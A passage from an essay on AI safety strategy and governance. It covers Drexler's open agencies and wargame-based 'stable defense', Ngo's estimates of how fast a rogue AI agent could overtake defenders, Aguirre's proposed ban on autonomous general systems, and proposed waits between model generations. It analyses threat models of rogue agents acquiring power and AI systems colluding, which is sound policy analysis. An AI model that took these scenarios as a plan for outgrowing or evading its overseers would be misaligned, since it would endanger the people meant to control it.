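An open agency that works perfectly doesn't stop someone else from building an unlimited agent, so Drexler thinks lasting safety requires "stable defense", meaning protection that holds whatever others build. He would have highly capable systems compete in simulated wargames, where some would search for ways to cause destruction or gain power and others would look for ways to block them in advance. If collusion among the systems is as fragile as he believes, people could use the results without trusting any single system. Ngo's summary of Drexler's view adds that AI services could help governments coordinate and carry out surveillance to prevent dangerous agents, if the political will exists.

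Ngo expects unified agents to overtake systems of services eventually. How soon would depend on the size of the defenders' lead and the difference in growth rates. Suppose the defenders have 100 times a rogue agent's capability, on some measure where that makes sense, and their capability doubles every year. A rogue agent whose capability doubled every eight months would catch up in about 13 years, while one whose capability doubled every three months would take just over two. The lead itself matters less than what the defenders build in the time it gives them.

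Some defences take years to build however good the planning is. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but a country without a vaccine factory would still have to build one. Defenders also have to succeed repeatedly. If they have a 98% chance of stopping each of 50 independent attacks, there is about a 64% chance that at least one gets through. They can tolerate that if each successful attack does limited damage, but not if a single one is catastrophic. The wargames also create a risk, because they produce detailed plans of attack that a rival could steal.

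Defence still has some value despite these objections, because a rogue agent would start with few resources and would have to acquire more while others were looking for it. But the objections affect where safety work is most useful. Ngo points out that cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. If most of the danger comes from unlimited agents, slightly reducing the chance that somebody builds one will do more than making open agencies slightly safer.

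### Rules for what people may build

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes barring systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which he considers the most dangerous combination. Developers could still build what he regards as tools, such as programs that predict protein structures, which can be extremely capable but are narrow, and self-driving cars, which act by themselves but only on roads.

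This comes close to putting Drexler's recommendation into law, and where it applied, it would remove much of the commercial penalty for using a limited design. But it would be hard to decide what counts as one system. In an open agency, the planner is general and intelligent but can't act, while an executor can act but has only one assignment. Each might pass Aguirre's test. The agency as a whole is general and intelligent, and it would also be highly autonomous if its owner replaced the people who choose the plans with a program that approved them automatically. A few lines of code could therefore make a legal system illegal without changing any model. The rule would have to apply to the systems people assemble and run, so inspectors would need to see how companies use their models as well as how they train them.

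Aguirre would also cap the computing power used to train and run AI. Regulators can count chips more easily than they can measure autonomy. But as methods improve, developers can build equally capable systems with less computing power, so a cap would allow more capable systems every year unless governments kept lowering it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would slow AI development without banning any type of system, and he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one.

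The wait would serve roughly the same purpose in AI research as the five handovers do in the fibrosis programme, because each generation would have to stop at a point where people could decide whether to continue. It would matter more as research sped up. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by half if a new generation takes six months to build, and more than doubles it if AI cuts the building time to two months. However fast the research became, a company could go through at most about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait.

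Much would depend on what "much stronger" means. After ten successive improvements of 7%, a model is almost twice as capable as the original, yet none of the steps might trigger a wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a review. Evaluators would also need tests that could find serious problems within two or three months, including those that appear only when thousands of copies work together.

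Both proposals bind only the developers that governments can reach. Suppose companies in one country are six months ahead of a foreign rival, both would otherwise advance at the same pace, and only the first country requires the wait. Its companies would lose their lead after two 90-day waits or three 60-day waits, and the next much stronger model might then come from a developer not bound by such a rule.
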